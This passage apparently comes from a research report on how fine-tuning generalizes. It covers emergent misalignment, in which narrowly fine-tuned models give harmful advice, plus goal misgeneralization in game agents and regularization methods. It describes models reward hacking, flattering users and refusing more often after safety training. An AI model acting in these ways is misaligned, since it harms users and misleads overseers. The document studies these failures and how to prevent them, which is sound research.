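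These results are strong evidence against the idea that every bad dataset activates the same evil character. They are weaker evidence against the idea that fine-tuning activates a mixture of traits in proportions that depend on the data. Wang and colleagues' findings are closer to a mixture, since none of their fine-tuned models behaved like the original model with any one feature turned up. But the mixture explanation is harder to refute, because enough traits in the right proportions could fit almost any pattern. To be useful, it would have to predict the pattern for a new dataset.

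### Loss of earlier safety training

A simpler possibility is that fine-tuning may overwrite the earlier training that taught the model to refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful suggestions. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) explains the effect this way. The harmful answers would then come from what the model learned in pretraining.

If narrow fine-tuning causes misalignment by undoing safety training, a misaligned model should do badly on the same questions as the pretrained model that never had that training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared the two question by question and found a correlation of about 0.3 in harmlessness scores. This is modest support, because some questions invite harmful answers from any model. They also trained models on human answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The most downvoted answers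 caused more misalignment, but the most upvoted ones also caused some, which bad advice can't easily explain.

Wang and colleagues tested more directly whether forgetting safety training explains the effect, using a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It started with a misalignment score of 7%, limited to a few narrow areas. After training on incorrect advice, this version and the ordinary GPT-4o both became broadly misaligned, to about the same degree. The first had no safety training to forget, so forgetting isn't necessary for the effect. If forgetting were sufficient, the models trained on correct advice should also have become misaligned, but they didn't.

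The speed of recovery also suggests that the good behavior survives narrow fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues misaligned a model by training it on insecure code, then trained it on secure code. About 120 secure examples brought its misalignment score down to 0.1%. These examples probably reactivated behavior that the insecure code had suppressed, since the model could hardly have relearned its safety training from code that contains no lessons about robbery or suicide.

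OpenAI's follow-up paper, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that many of the features most suppressed by training on bad advice are associated with answering questions or giving advice. Restoring the most suppressed feature brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested, without making the answers incoherent. However, weakening such features in the original model often did little harm, while strengthening the toxic persona made that model misaligned. Loss of the helpful character therefore seems to be a partial cause of emergent misalignment.

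### Tokens that every conversation shares

Chat software wraps each message in fixed marker tokens that show who is speaking. The marker that opens the assistant's reply is the same whether the user has asked about Python or a headache. If fine-tuning attaches a behavior to that marker, every later conversation will contain the trigger. A June 2026 proposal calls this explanation the Piggyback Hypothesis.

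OpenAI's follow-up fits the idea well. In chat conversations, the helpful-assistant feature that fell furthest is most active on the last token of the marker that opens every assistant reply, and no other feature is as active there. The persona and template-token explanations may therefore partly describe the same process, in which the model sets up its persona for the reply at the marker.

Zhao and colleagues tested the role of these tokens by activation patching. They ran a fine-tuned model on a prompt but replaced its activations at chosen tokens with the original model's. If the trained behavior disappeared, it had depended on those tokens. In a model that mentioned goblins only under its training prompt, replacing activations at the system prompt and the start of the user's turn removed much of the behavior, while replacing them at the assistant marker did little. The reverse was true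 of a model trained under "You are a helpful assistant", which mentioned goblins under many other prompts too.

The system prompt used in training also helped predict how widely a behavior spread. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned 120 models under 15 system prompts, after measuring how far each prompt moved the model's activations from their default state. Behaviors learned under prompts closer to the default spread more widely. The correlation between distance and narrowness was 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B. They then trained a model to answer under a "playful" prompt as it would by default. When the model later learned sycophancy under that prompt, the behavior's narrowness was 5.6 points, compared with 26.0 without the earlier training. Training the model to answer under the playful prompt like an unrelated character also reduced narrowness, to between 11.3 and 14.0 points, so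 closeness to the default may not be the whole cause.

The behaviors in this study were goblin mentions, short reasoning, sycophancy and reward hacking, and the patching results cover only goblins and reward hacking. It is still an inference that insecure code leads to malice by the same route. There is some evidence that fine-tuning changes a model's activations in a way that doesn't depend on the prompt. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the activations of models, including emergently misaligned ones, before and after narrow fine-tuning on the first few tokens of random text. The difference revealed the subject of the training data, and adding it to the activations produced text that resembled the data.

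### Overlap between training and test prompts

A constant trigger can't explain why the same model answers some questions harmfully and others well. Zhang and colleagues look for the answer in the prompts. If a test question produces activations similar to those of the training questions, a change that teaches the model to answer the training questions differently should also affect the test question. They measure this as

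$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\lVert P_k(a-\mu)\rVert}{\lVert a-\mu\rVert}$$

where $a$ is the activation for the test question and $\mu$ is the average for the training questions. $P_k$ keeps only the part of the difference that lies along the $k$ directions in which the training questions vary most. An overlap of 1 means that these directions capture the difference completely.

The more a test question's activations overlapped with those of the training questions before fine-tuning, the more similarly they shifted during fine-tuning. At a middle layer, overlap measured along 128 directions at each question's last token accounted for 84% of the variation in this similarity, compared with 3% for random directions. At the final layer, overlap accounted for only 26%. The experiment covered just three combinations of model, training data and test questions, all with 32-billion-parameter Qwen models.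 It also measured changes in activations, which don't always lead to harmful answers.

Li and colleagues found that fine-tuned models tended to answer prompts more harmfully the closer those prompts were to the training data. They took 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer harmfully and measured each prompt's distance from the center of the training data in the original model. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and harmfulness after fine-tuning averaged −0.73. Before fine-tuning it was only −0.07, so the nearby prompts weren't simply more dangerous to begin with. The −0.73 figure overstates how well distance predicts any one answer, because the researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the result from the best-performing layer.

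Li and colleagues also tested the idea by changing the training data. The test questions are conversational, so training data written as code should be less similar to them. They rewrote bad medical advice as code that returned the same advice, and rewrote insecure code as a conversation about programming. The code version caused less misalignment in every comparison, with an average reduction of 52.5%. This is strong evidence that format matters separately from content. It may also help explain why training on insecure code causes relatively little misalignment in many models.

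In a finer test, adding a few random tokens to the end of a question barely changed its meaning but moved harmfulness scores across a range of 50 to 75 points out of 100. Changes in distance didn't predict which additions made the answers worse. A direction fitted to the harmfulness scores of other prompts predicted this better, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.75.

Overlap helps predict which prompts fine-tuning will affect, but it doesn't explain why training on insecure code would lead a model to advise robbing a bank rather than, say, to talk about Python. Explaining that requires some account, such as personas, of which traits go together in the model.

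### Political preferences and implanted beliefs

If influence fades with distance from the training data, ordinary preferences should spread unevenly too. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning workshop at ICML, tested this by fine-tuning models on liberal or conservative conversations, then asking them direct political questions and broader questions about worldview. The political shift shrank as the questions grew more distant in meaning from the training data, but it still affected the models' behavior on a separate task that measured gender bias.

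Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, found a more striking spread. They trained models on 200 dry economics questions with left- or right-leaning answers, then tested them on 500 prompts on subjects from criminal justice to technology habits. The models' views shifted on topics far outside economics. Training on music preferences had a similar effect, as did training on finance questions of the kind a company might use. Giving a model a few examples in its prompt moved its views in the same direction but not as far.

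The two studies are compatible because an effect can reach distant topics and still be weaker there. Terry's sports experiment had a different result, as the expected split between a liberal "coastal" model and a conservative "southern" one did not appear. Graham and colleagues note that their models seemed to adopt specific personas that depended on details of the data instead of becoming purely right-wing. A developer might therefore predict that a preference will spread but not which other opinions will come with it.

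The workshop study also implanted beliefs by training models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. This changed the models' sentiment on questions directly about those subjects, but not on loosely related ones, and it didn't change their behavior on later tasks. The researchers conclude that stated preferences carry over to actions more readily than beliefs implanted as facts. This fits the persona account, in which a conversation shows how the assistant behaves and a document only describes the world. But the two kinds of training also differed in subject matter, so format may not account for all of the difference.

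Training a model on false facts can also affect its behavior broadly. *Narrow finetuning is different* describes models that brought up false facts from their training documents in conversations only loosely related to those facts. The post suggests that narrow fine-tuning has different effects from mixing the same data into a broader training set, which is closer to how developers train the models they release.

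## Varied training data and examples that separate the features

If a dataset of bad medical advice also included good answers about cooking or law, a model that gave bad advice everywhere would get those questions wrong. The good answers are separating examples because they distinguish giving bad medical advice from giving bad advice in general, which variety alone may not do. Mixing safety data into a harmful fine-tuning set works the same way.

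In the earlier example, the accurate answer was the longer one in 980 of 1,000 comparisons. Suppose the trainers add 9,000 comparisons on new topics and in new writing styles, and the accurate answer is still the longer one 98% of the time. The new data may help the model handle unfamiliar topics, but a model that picks the longer answer still scores 98%.

Suppose the trainers keep the original topics but find 200 comparisons in which the accurate answer is the shorter one, instead of 20. Putting the best possible weight on length, and none on accuracy, then lowers the DPO loss only from 0.693 to 0.500, which is 28% of the way to zero, compared with 86% before. Learning about accuracy can therefore reduce the loss by much more than before, although the data is no more varied in subject or style.

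### Random levels and random coins

Agents trained on the video game CoinRun show the same difference. Software generates every level, so the layout, obstacles and enemies change from one to the next. The agent starts at the left and earns a reward only for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. The agents learned to cross levels they had never seen, but when the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level.

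The variety may even have made this failure possible. Langosco and colleagues argue that agents need varied levels to learn skills that still work in a new setting. Without them, an agent tends to memorize sequences of moves, so in a new level it gets stuck or dies instead of heading competently for the wrong place.

The researchers then trained more agents with the coin at a random spot in some of the levels. Doing this in 2% of the levels was enough to make agents go for the coin far more reliably, and larger shares helped further.

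That 2% gave the agents only a small incentive to seek the coin itself. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the original *CoinRun* experiment and found that an agent trained only with the coin on the right still picked up 59% of randomly placed coins. If 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins, such an agent would miss the coin because of its position in less than 1% of all levels.

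The trained agent collected most of its 59% of the coins by accident. A simple program that only ran and jumped to the right collected 55.5%, and Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent did slightly better because it avoided obstacles. At DeepMind, Shah and colleagues found that their original agent earned nearly the same reward when they made the coin invisible. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so those agents may have had a weak preference for coins, though a raw count of coins collected would greatly overstate it.

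Langosco and colleagues also checked what the agents had learned in place of "get the coin". Each agent had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward and guided the actor's training. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher near the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. All 114 times, the actor kept running right through it, even though the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall.

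So the actor followed a direction while the critic responded to something like the wall. Adding walls in the middle of levels would separate the coin from the wall, but an agent that always ran right would still get every coin. Placing the coin at random separates it from the wall, the direction and the end of the level.

### How far separating examples have to go

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese at a random place inside a region around that corner, and enlarged the region in steps. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. But the agents still used location as a guide until the region was quite large, which the researchers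 found somewhat surprising.

A likely reason is that the cheese in these mazes was not always in the exact corner but was always in the upper right part of the maze. An agent could therefore succeed in every training maze by going to that area first and then looking for the cheese. If a network already relies on a feature, a few exceptions may only slightly loosen its existing rule.

Shah and colleagues got a more encouraging result in CoinRun. After training with coins placed at random within the rightmost 20% of each level, their agents went for coins anywhere in the level. The results may differ because a CoinRun agent has less to learn. It passes near most coins on its way to the right, so it only needs to learn to grab the ones it meets. A maze agent has to choose a route, and reaching cheese in the lower left may require one it never needed in training. Neither team tested this explanation.

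Longer training episodes can also provide examples that separate the features. Shah and colleagues built a grid world where an agent earned points for apples and lost them when monsters caught it. Shields gave protection but no points. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was nearly always sensible. In 200-step episodes, this agent usually destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes didn't have this problem, because its training included time without monsters, which separated "collect shields" from "collect shields when there are monsters".

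Trainers can add such cases only if they know which features to separate. Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world stay fixed during training. They imagine a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic for a user who always met friends in restaurants. The training data fits both "book a restaurant" and "arrange what the user wants", and nobody building the assistant in 2019 would have thought to include a pandemic.

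### Searching for the cases where an agent loses most

One way to reduce the need for foresight is to let the training process look for separating examples itself. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study a method that trains an agent on the levels where it falls furthest short of what was possible. They call this shortfall regret:

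$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is a level, $\pi$ is the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), and $V$ is the policy's expected reward in that level. The first term is the expected reward of the best possible policy.

Ordinary training aims for the highest average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose 1% of mazes have the cheese away from the corner and each maze is worth at most one point. An agent that always goes to the corner can average 0.99, so learning to go to the cheese instead would raise its average by at most 0.01. More generally, let $\alpha$ be the share of levels that separate the two goals, as these mazes do, and let training stop once the average is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training can stop at a policy that pursues the wrong goal.

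Minimax regret training instead looks for the policy with the smallest regret in the levels that are worst for it:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\theta}\; G(\pi;\theta)$$

The agent that always goes to the corner has a regret of up to one point on a maze where the cheese is elsewhere, however rare such mazes are. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy acts optimally in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum loses at most $\varepsilon$ in any level, and therefore at most $\varepsilon$ on average in any mix of those levels it meets after training.

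No practical program can check every level. The simpler of the two methods in the study, a form of prioritized level replay, approximates the search as follows:

1. Generate a batch of levels from the ordinary training mix and have the current agent play them.
2. Estimate the agent's regret in each level, and keep the levels with the highest estimates in a store of fixed size.
3. Train the agent on levels drawn from the store, and update their estimates.
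4. Repeat, so that levels the agent has mastered drop out and harder ones replace them.

An agent that always runs to the corner has almost no regret in ordinary mazes, where the cheese is in the corner, so the store fills up with mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. When the agent trains on these, it no longer earns the reward by going to the corner. The second method, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to stored mazes and keeps the changed mazes that produce high regret.

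Choosing levels by regret works better than choosing those with the lowest reward would. Any agent would score zero in a maze where walls block off the cheese, and would learn nothing from training there. Its regret in that maze is also zero, so the method does not select it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared these methods with ordinary training in three grid worlds. The cheese was usually in a corner in the first and on a dish in the second. The third had keys and chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Langosco and colleagues had found that agents trained with many chests and few keys kept collecting keys they didn't need when keys became plentiful.

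With ordinary training, agents pursued the wrong goal until separating levels made up about 10% of the mix in the corner and key games, and about 1% in the dish game. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods worked at 1%, and some worked at lower shares. The best version, ACCEL with exact regret values, worked in all three games at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

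The 10% threshold is hard to reconcile with CoinRun, where 2% was enough. Memorization of the exceptions is an unlikely explanation, since ordinary training generated new mazes throughout, though it might explain why a classifier needs many exceptions, as with the Waterbirds photographs. In the dish game, much longer training made ordinary agents slightly more robust, so the threshold depends partly on how long training lasts. A developer can't assume that a percentage that is safe for one task will be safe for another.

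The exact regret values came from a program that solved each maze, but real tasks rarely have such a program. The practical alternative was to estimate regret as the highest reward the agent had ever earned in a level minus its current average reward. In the key game, the agent rarely earned a high reward in the separating levels, so the estimate was much too low there, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

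The search must also be able to find separating levels. If the training mix contains none, the replay method has none to store. ACCEL still succeeded in that case, but only when its random changes could create separating levels, for instance by moving the cheese out of the corner.

Both methods also assume that the reward is correct in the separating levels. A maze program can always check whether the mouse reached the cheese. For a language model, human graders may prefer flattery in the cases that separate it from honesty, and training on more of those cases would strengthen the wrong preference. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such rare cases and leave the problem to future work.

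### The cost of too little variety, and of a lot

How a dataset combines facts with sentence patterns can change how a language model generalizes, even when each fact and each pattern appears equally often. Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) isolated this effect in *Facts in Stats* by training very small transformers on artificial text. Each "fact" was a pair of tokens that belonged together, like a country and its capital. Each template was a pattern of background tokens with two slots for a fact. They used 100 facts and 10 templates, and varied the number of templates each fact appeared in from one to nine. They then tested each fact in the templates where it had never appeared.

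When the position of the slots differed between templates, models trained on a fact in only one or two templates recalled it almost perfectly in familiar templates but made severe errors in new ones. More training didn't fix this. When the slots were always in the same place, low template variety only slightly delayed factual recall.

High variety (nine templates per fact) also slowed learning, even in the templates the models had trained on. After about 3,000 training steps, models trained with intermediate variety did best. By 16,000 steps, those trained with high variety had caught up and overtaken those trained with little variety. A developer who can train for only a few steps could therefore wrongly conclude that varied data made the model worse.

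A rule that handles every combination also fits the low-variety data perfectly, but training on that data leads to a different solution. To find out where in the network this happens, Behnia and colleagues took a model trained with low variety and retrained only its output layer on highly varied data. The model barely improved, so its internal features were already unsuitable. When they instead kept the features of a high-variety model and retrained only the output layer on low-variety data, the model generalized perfectly.

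But those good features were fragile. When Behnia and colleagues continued training the whole network on low-variety data, it did worse on new combinations. If preferences behave similarly, a narrow final stage of training could undo what varied data achieved earlier. This is an analogy, since the study used artificial facts and four-layer models and didn't test preferences.

### Beneficial behavior taught in one domain

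The strongest evidence on how varied training data affects language models' values comes from an OpenAI paper, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues listed 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, willingness to accept correction, and planning for what might go wrong. They had a language model write conversations that tested these traits in 12 domains, from law to creative writing. In one conversation, a director wants brighter lights on 620 warehouse robots within 50 minutes, which would require updating their firmware while most of them are working. A good answer avoids the update if possible, or else updates only a few charging robots, with a way to reverse it.

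The researchers designed the conversations so that neither generic helpfulness nor a blanket refusal would be a good response. Many of them are what this report calls separating examples. A model that only does what the user asks would update all the robots, and one that only avoids risk would refuse to help.

They then trained a model with reinforcement learning, using these conversations for 5% of the data and OpenAI's standard mix for the rest. A baseline model received the same amount of training on the standard mix alone. The new model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, which covered deception, reward hacking, health advice and other subjects. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. Many of the evaluations are internal to OpenAI, so outsiders can't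 repeat them all.

Another version used only health conversations for the 5%. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400. A third version left out all health and science conversations and still improved on health evaluations.

In this experiment, the reward mattered more than the conversations, and varied prompts alone had little effect on the model's values. When the researchers kept the original 5% of conversations but rewarded generic helpfulness and instruction-following, the model did not improve significantly on any of 10 representative evaluations. With the original reward, it improved significantly on seven of them.

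Some of the gain came from the trained model refusing more often. It refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5%. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared only the cases in which neither model refused. The trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, with an average gain of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. But seven of the 20 measured traits it had been trained on. On the other 13, the average gain calculated from the reported figures was about 0.06, and the two models scored almost the same on scheming and on deception in written reasoning. The gain was also smaller on evaluations built from real user traffic, where it averaged 3.6 points.

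The health-only result shows that a preference learned in one domain can reach distant ones, and the ethical-advice chats that Kutasov and colleagues used at Anthropic showed the same. But Jagadeesh and colleagues didn't compare the health-only and 12-domain versions on the same evaluations, so the published results don't show how much the other 11 domains added, if anything.

The health-only model also had other sources of variety. The remaining 95% of its reinforcement learning data was OpenAI's standard mix, and its broad pretraining may already have given it a general trait of honesty that rewards for honest medical answers could strengthen. A CoinRun agent has no general preference for coins to strengthen, which may be why it needed coins in varied places while the language model needed only one domain. The two experiments differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

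The evaluations may also have been less distant than they seem. For example, a test for cheating on code and a test for false medical claims may both measure honesty. Across 13 OpenAI models and 33 evaluations, a single component accounted for 28.2% of the variation in scores, compared with the 15% to 21% expected from unrelated evaluations. Jagadeesh and colleagues treat this shared structure as part of their hypothesis. If they are right, the 44 improvements are partly repeated measurements of the same change.

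The trained preferences were also harder to override with a prompt. When a prompt told the models to give poor medical guidance, the baseline's average score on health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. Both models responded about equally to a prompt asking for careful guidance, so the training hadn't simply made the model ignore instructions.

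In another test, the researchers fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, which usually causes emergent misalignment. The beneficially trained model became almost as bad at health questions as the comparison model, but its score on general alignment questions fell by 0.07, compared with 0.46 for the comparison model. This protection may come from extensive reinforcement learning in general rather than from the beneficial traits, because the comparison model in this test had gone through no reinforcement learning.

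### Carrying a preference into a new domain

Developers often have preference data for one kind of task and want the model to do well on another. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested how well this works in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, using two open models of seven and eight billion parameters. They trained the models to summarize informal Reddit posts, then had them summarize news articles. A separate language model compared each summary with one written by a person, and the win rate was the share of summaries it judged better than the human-written ones.

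Llama-3.1-8B trained on Reddit demonstrations alone won 59.6% of comparisons on Reddit posts but only 36.1% on news. Adding news demonstrations raised its news win rate to 57.3% without lowering its Reddit win rate.

The added demonstrations also helped when the researchers then trained the model with DPO, even though all the preference pairs still came from Reddit. Llama won 68.5% of comparisons on news with demonstrations from both domains, but at most 58.1% without any news demonstrations. The model therefore didn't need news preferences to benefit from the Reddit ones.

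A small gap between domains can mean that the model learned little in either, so the gap alone is a poor way to judge training data. With Reddit data alone, OLMo-3-7B won about 41% of comparisons in both domains after DPO, roughly the same as before training. With mixed demonstrations, it won 87.8% on Reddit and 66.9% on news. The gap grew to 21 points, but the model had become much better in both domains.

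Synthetic preferences produced the highest win rates on news. Karouzos and colleagues had a larger model summarize the news articles, then labeled each of its summaries as better than the original human one. Llama models trained on demonstrations from this data won 83.4% of comparisons on news. Models trained on a tenth of the data won 83.7%, so relevance to the new domain mattered much more than quantity.

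Two things limit what these scores show. The training labels favored a model's summary over a person's, and the judge had to make the same kind of comparison, so the training closely resembled the test. The models' outputs also became much less varied, and 16 sampled summaries of the same article were nearly identical in meaning. Training data can extend a preference to a new domain while reducing the variety of ways the model satisfies it.

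The researchers also trained models on answers from a Reddit forum for engineers and tested them on one for cooks. Win rates hardly changed between the forums, which suggests that a preference for clear, direct answers carries over easily. But the models often answered cooking questions like engineers. When asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, one model explained how the vegetables soak up fat that might otherwise smoke or catch fire. The judge tended to score such answers as helpful, so the win rate didn't show that the engineering style had carried over too.

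## Weight decay, early stopping and other limits on the weights

Separating examples increase the training loss of a network that relies on an incidental feature, but a large network can avoid much of that increase by memorizing the examples, as happened with the Waterbirds photographs. Memorizing requires larger weights, so trainers can try to discourage it by keeping the weights small, or by stopping before the network has had time to memorize.

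### What an L2 penalty favors

An L2 penalty adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{training loss} + \lambda \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

Each $\theta_i$ is a weight, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With plain gradient descent, the penalty has the same effect as weight decay. If two solutions fit the data equally well, the one with smaller weights has the lower total loss.

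Which solution has smaller weights depends on the scale of the features. Suppose a model scores answers by adding up weighted features, and the accurate answer is always the longer one. The accurate answer must score 1 point higher than the other answer, and the two differ by 1 on the accuracy feature and by 3 on the length feature. Using accuracy alone takes a weight of 1, so the sum of squared weights is 1. Using length alone takes a weight of 1/3, for a sum of 0.11. The smallest possible sum is 0.10, with a weight of 0.1 on accuracy and 0.3 on length.

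Length then supplies 0.9 of the 1 point, and accuracy supplies 0.1. If a later pair has a short accurate answer and a long inaccurate one, the accurate answer scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and the model picks the wrong one. If accuracy had the larger scale instead, the accurate answer would score +0.8 under the same penalty, and the model would pick the right one. Scale has the same role here as availability in Hermann and colleagues' experiments.

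A few separating examples don't remove the problem. In the earlier dataset of 1,000 comparisons, the longer answer was the accurate one in 980. Let $s$ be the scale of length relative to accuracy. If the model minimizes squared error plus the penalty, the influence of length divided by that of accuracy is

$$\frac{0.96\,\lambda s^2}{0.0784\,s^2 + \lambda}$$

| Scale of length | No penalty | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
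|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third of accuracy | 0 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Same as accuracy | 0 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| Three times accuracy | 0 | 0.12 | 1.07 | 5.07 |

When the penalty is above 1, the model picks the longer answer in all 20 exceptions. With no penalty, length doesn't affect its choices, so the penalty causes this small model to rely on length.

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove a more general version of this result for linear models with many features. They measure reliance on an incidental feature by pairing, for example, the background from a picture of a boat with an unrelated object, and checking whether the output still follows the original label. Without a penalty, and with enough data to determine the weights, the expected reliance is zero. They also prove that the penalty strength $\lambda$ with the lowest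 ordinary test loss lies in a range where reliance is positive and still rises as the penalty grows. Tuning $\lambda$ on held-out data from the training domain therefore leaves some reliance on the incidental feature.

These proofs assume that the intended feature determines the label, apart from noise, and that the model can use that feature in a weighted sum. A deep network may first have to learn the intended feature, and it can also memorize, so a penalty could help it in ways the linear model leaves out.

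### Training for the worst-off group

Sagawa and colleagues studied networks that could memorize their training data. Besides Waterbirds, they used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labeled by hair color, in which only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. Their third dataset, MultiNLI, contains pairs of sentences labeled by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Training pairs with words such as "never" were usually contradictions, and only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs had both such a word and a second sentence that followed from the first.

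Instead of the average loss over all examples, Sagawa and colleagues minimized the loss of the worst-off group:

$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{g}\; L_g(\theta)$$

Here $L_g$ is the average loss on group $g$. The algorithm, group DRO (distributionally robust optimization), gives each group a share of the training weight and increases that share during training for groups with high loss.

With default settings, this objective helped somewhat on Waterbirds and hardly at all on the other two datasets. The networks had fitted nearly every training example, including those in the small groups, so the loss was already close to zero even for the worst group, and the objective had almost nothing left to improve.

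The researchers then raised the L2 penalty far above its usual 0.0001, to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. In separate runs, they stopped training after a few epochs. Both methods kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. The table gives accuracy on new examples from the worst group.

| Dataset and objective | Default settings | Strong L2 penalty | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
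| Waterbirds, average loss | 60.0% | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| Waterbirds, worst-group loss | 76.9% | 84.6% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, average loss | 41.1% | 37.8% | 25.0% |
| CelebA, worst-group loss | 41.1% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, average loss | 65.7% | not listed | 66.0% |
| MultiNLI, worst-group loss | 66.4% | not listed | 77.7% |

On the two image datasets, limiting the weights without changing the objective lowered accuracy on the worst group. A network that can't memorize its training set has to get some examples wrong, and the average loss is lowest when those come from small groups. Under the strong penalty, accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group fell to 35.7% even on the training images. With the same penalty and the worst-group objective, it was 97.5%, and most of that accuracy carried over to new images.

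Networks still generalized less well on small groups. In the penalized Waterbirds network, accuracy dropped by 15.4 points between training and test for the smallest group, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant, so that training gave small groups more weight. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

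MultiNLI is the most relevant of the three to this report because the network was BERT, an early pretrained language model. A stronger L2 penalty left BERT's worst-group results similar or made them worse, and only early stopping helped. BERT's default settings also included dropout, which switches off random units during training to discourage reliance on any one of them. With this default dropout, BERT still fit 99.9% of the training examples.

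### What later work changed

Group DRO requires somebody to name the incidental feature and label every training example for it. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, describe later methods that avoid this by giving less weight to examples the network learns early, which are often those where the incidental feature gives the right answer. They also cite Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2022), who achieved competitive worst-group accuracy just by balancing the data. Sagawa and colleagues had tried a form of balancing in which they sampled all groups equally often. This reached 88.0% on Waterbirds, against 91.4% for their best group DRO model, but did slightly worse than ordinary training on MultiNLI.

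Barsbey and colleagues also varied the L2 penalty in networks trained on the average loss. In one dataset of colored digits, color matched the label in 97.5% of training images. On test images without that correlation, accuracy ranged from 71.7% to 89.7% depending on the penalty's strength. In another dataset, which paired digits with photographs, it ranged from 24.2% to 47.1%. So a penalty can make a large difference without a worst-group objective, though large learning rates did about as well or better. These networks normally trained until they fitted every image, whereas Sagawa and colleagues used penalties strong enough to prevent that. A moderate penalty may discourage memorizing while still letting the network learn to classify small groups correctly, but neither paper tests this.

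The effect of weight decay can also be mistaken for that of another method. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) compares techniques in which people mark the irrelevant parts of training images. For four of them, worst-group accuracy depended on the strength of weight decay and hardly at all on how many images were marked. Another technique showed the opposite pattern, failing only when no images were marked.

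Other researchers apply the penalty to the network's internal features instead of its weights. *Elastic Representation* (2025) reports much better worst-group accuracy than weight decay on Waterbirds and CelebA, with little loss of average accuracy. As the penalty grew, accuracy on the smaller CelebA groups rose until it passed the average, but too strong a penalty outweighs the classification loss.

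A theoretical result may explain why plain weight decay is unreliable. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) shows that, in a simplified model, worst-group error depends on a trade-off between a classifier's alignment with the incidental feature and its alignment with the intended one. If weight decay shrank both alignments by the same factor, it would leave the balance between them unchanged.

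### Circuit efficiency and the critical dataset size

The most detailed explanation of how weight decay could favor a better rule comes from small networks that learn arithmetic. Some of these networks fit all their training examples early but fail on new ones, and begin to get the new ones right only after much more training. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes that two circuits, or internal mechanisms, compete in such a network. One memorizes the training examples and the other computes the general rule. A circuit is efficient if it uses small weights to produce large logits, the raw scores that the network turns into probabilities.

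The memorizing circuit forms first because it is quicker to learn. Even after the network gets every training example right, the training loss keeps falling as the logits grow, while weight decay shrinks the weights. Once the general circuit has formed, training can lower the total loss by shifting weight from the less efficient memorizing circuit to the general one. Accuracy on new examples then rises, long after training accuracy has reached 100%.

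Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data. A circuit needs more weight to handle a new training example unless it already predicts that example. Memorization therefore becomes less efficient with almost every new example, while the general rule's efficiency stays the same. At some critical dataset size, the two are equally efficient.

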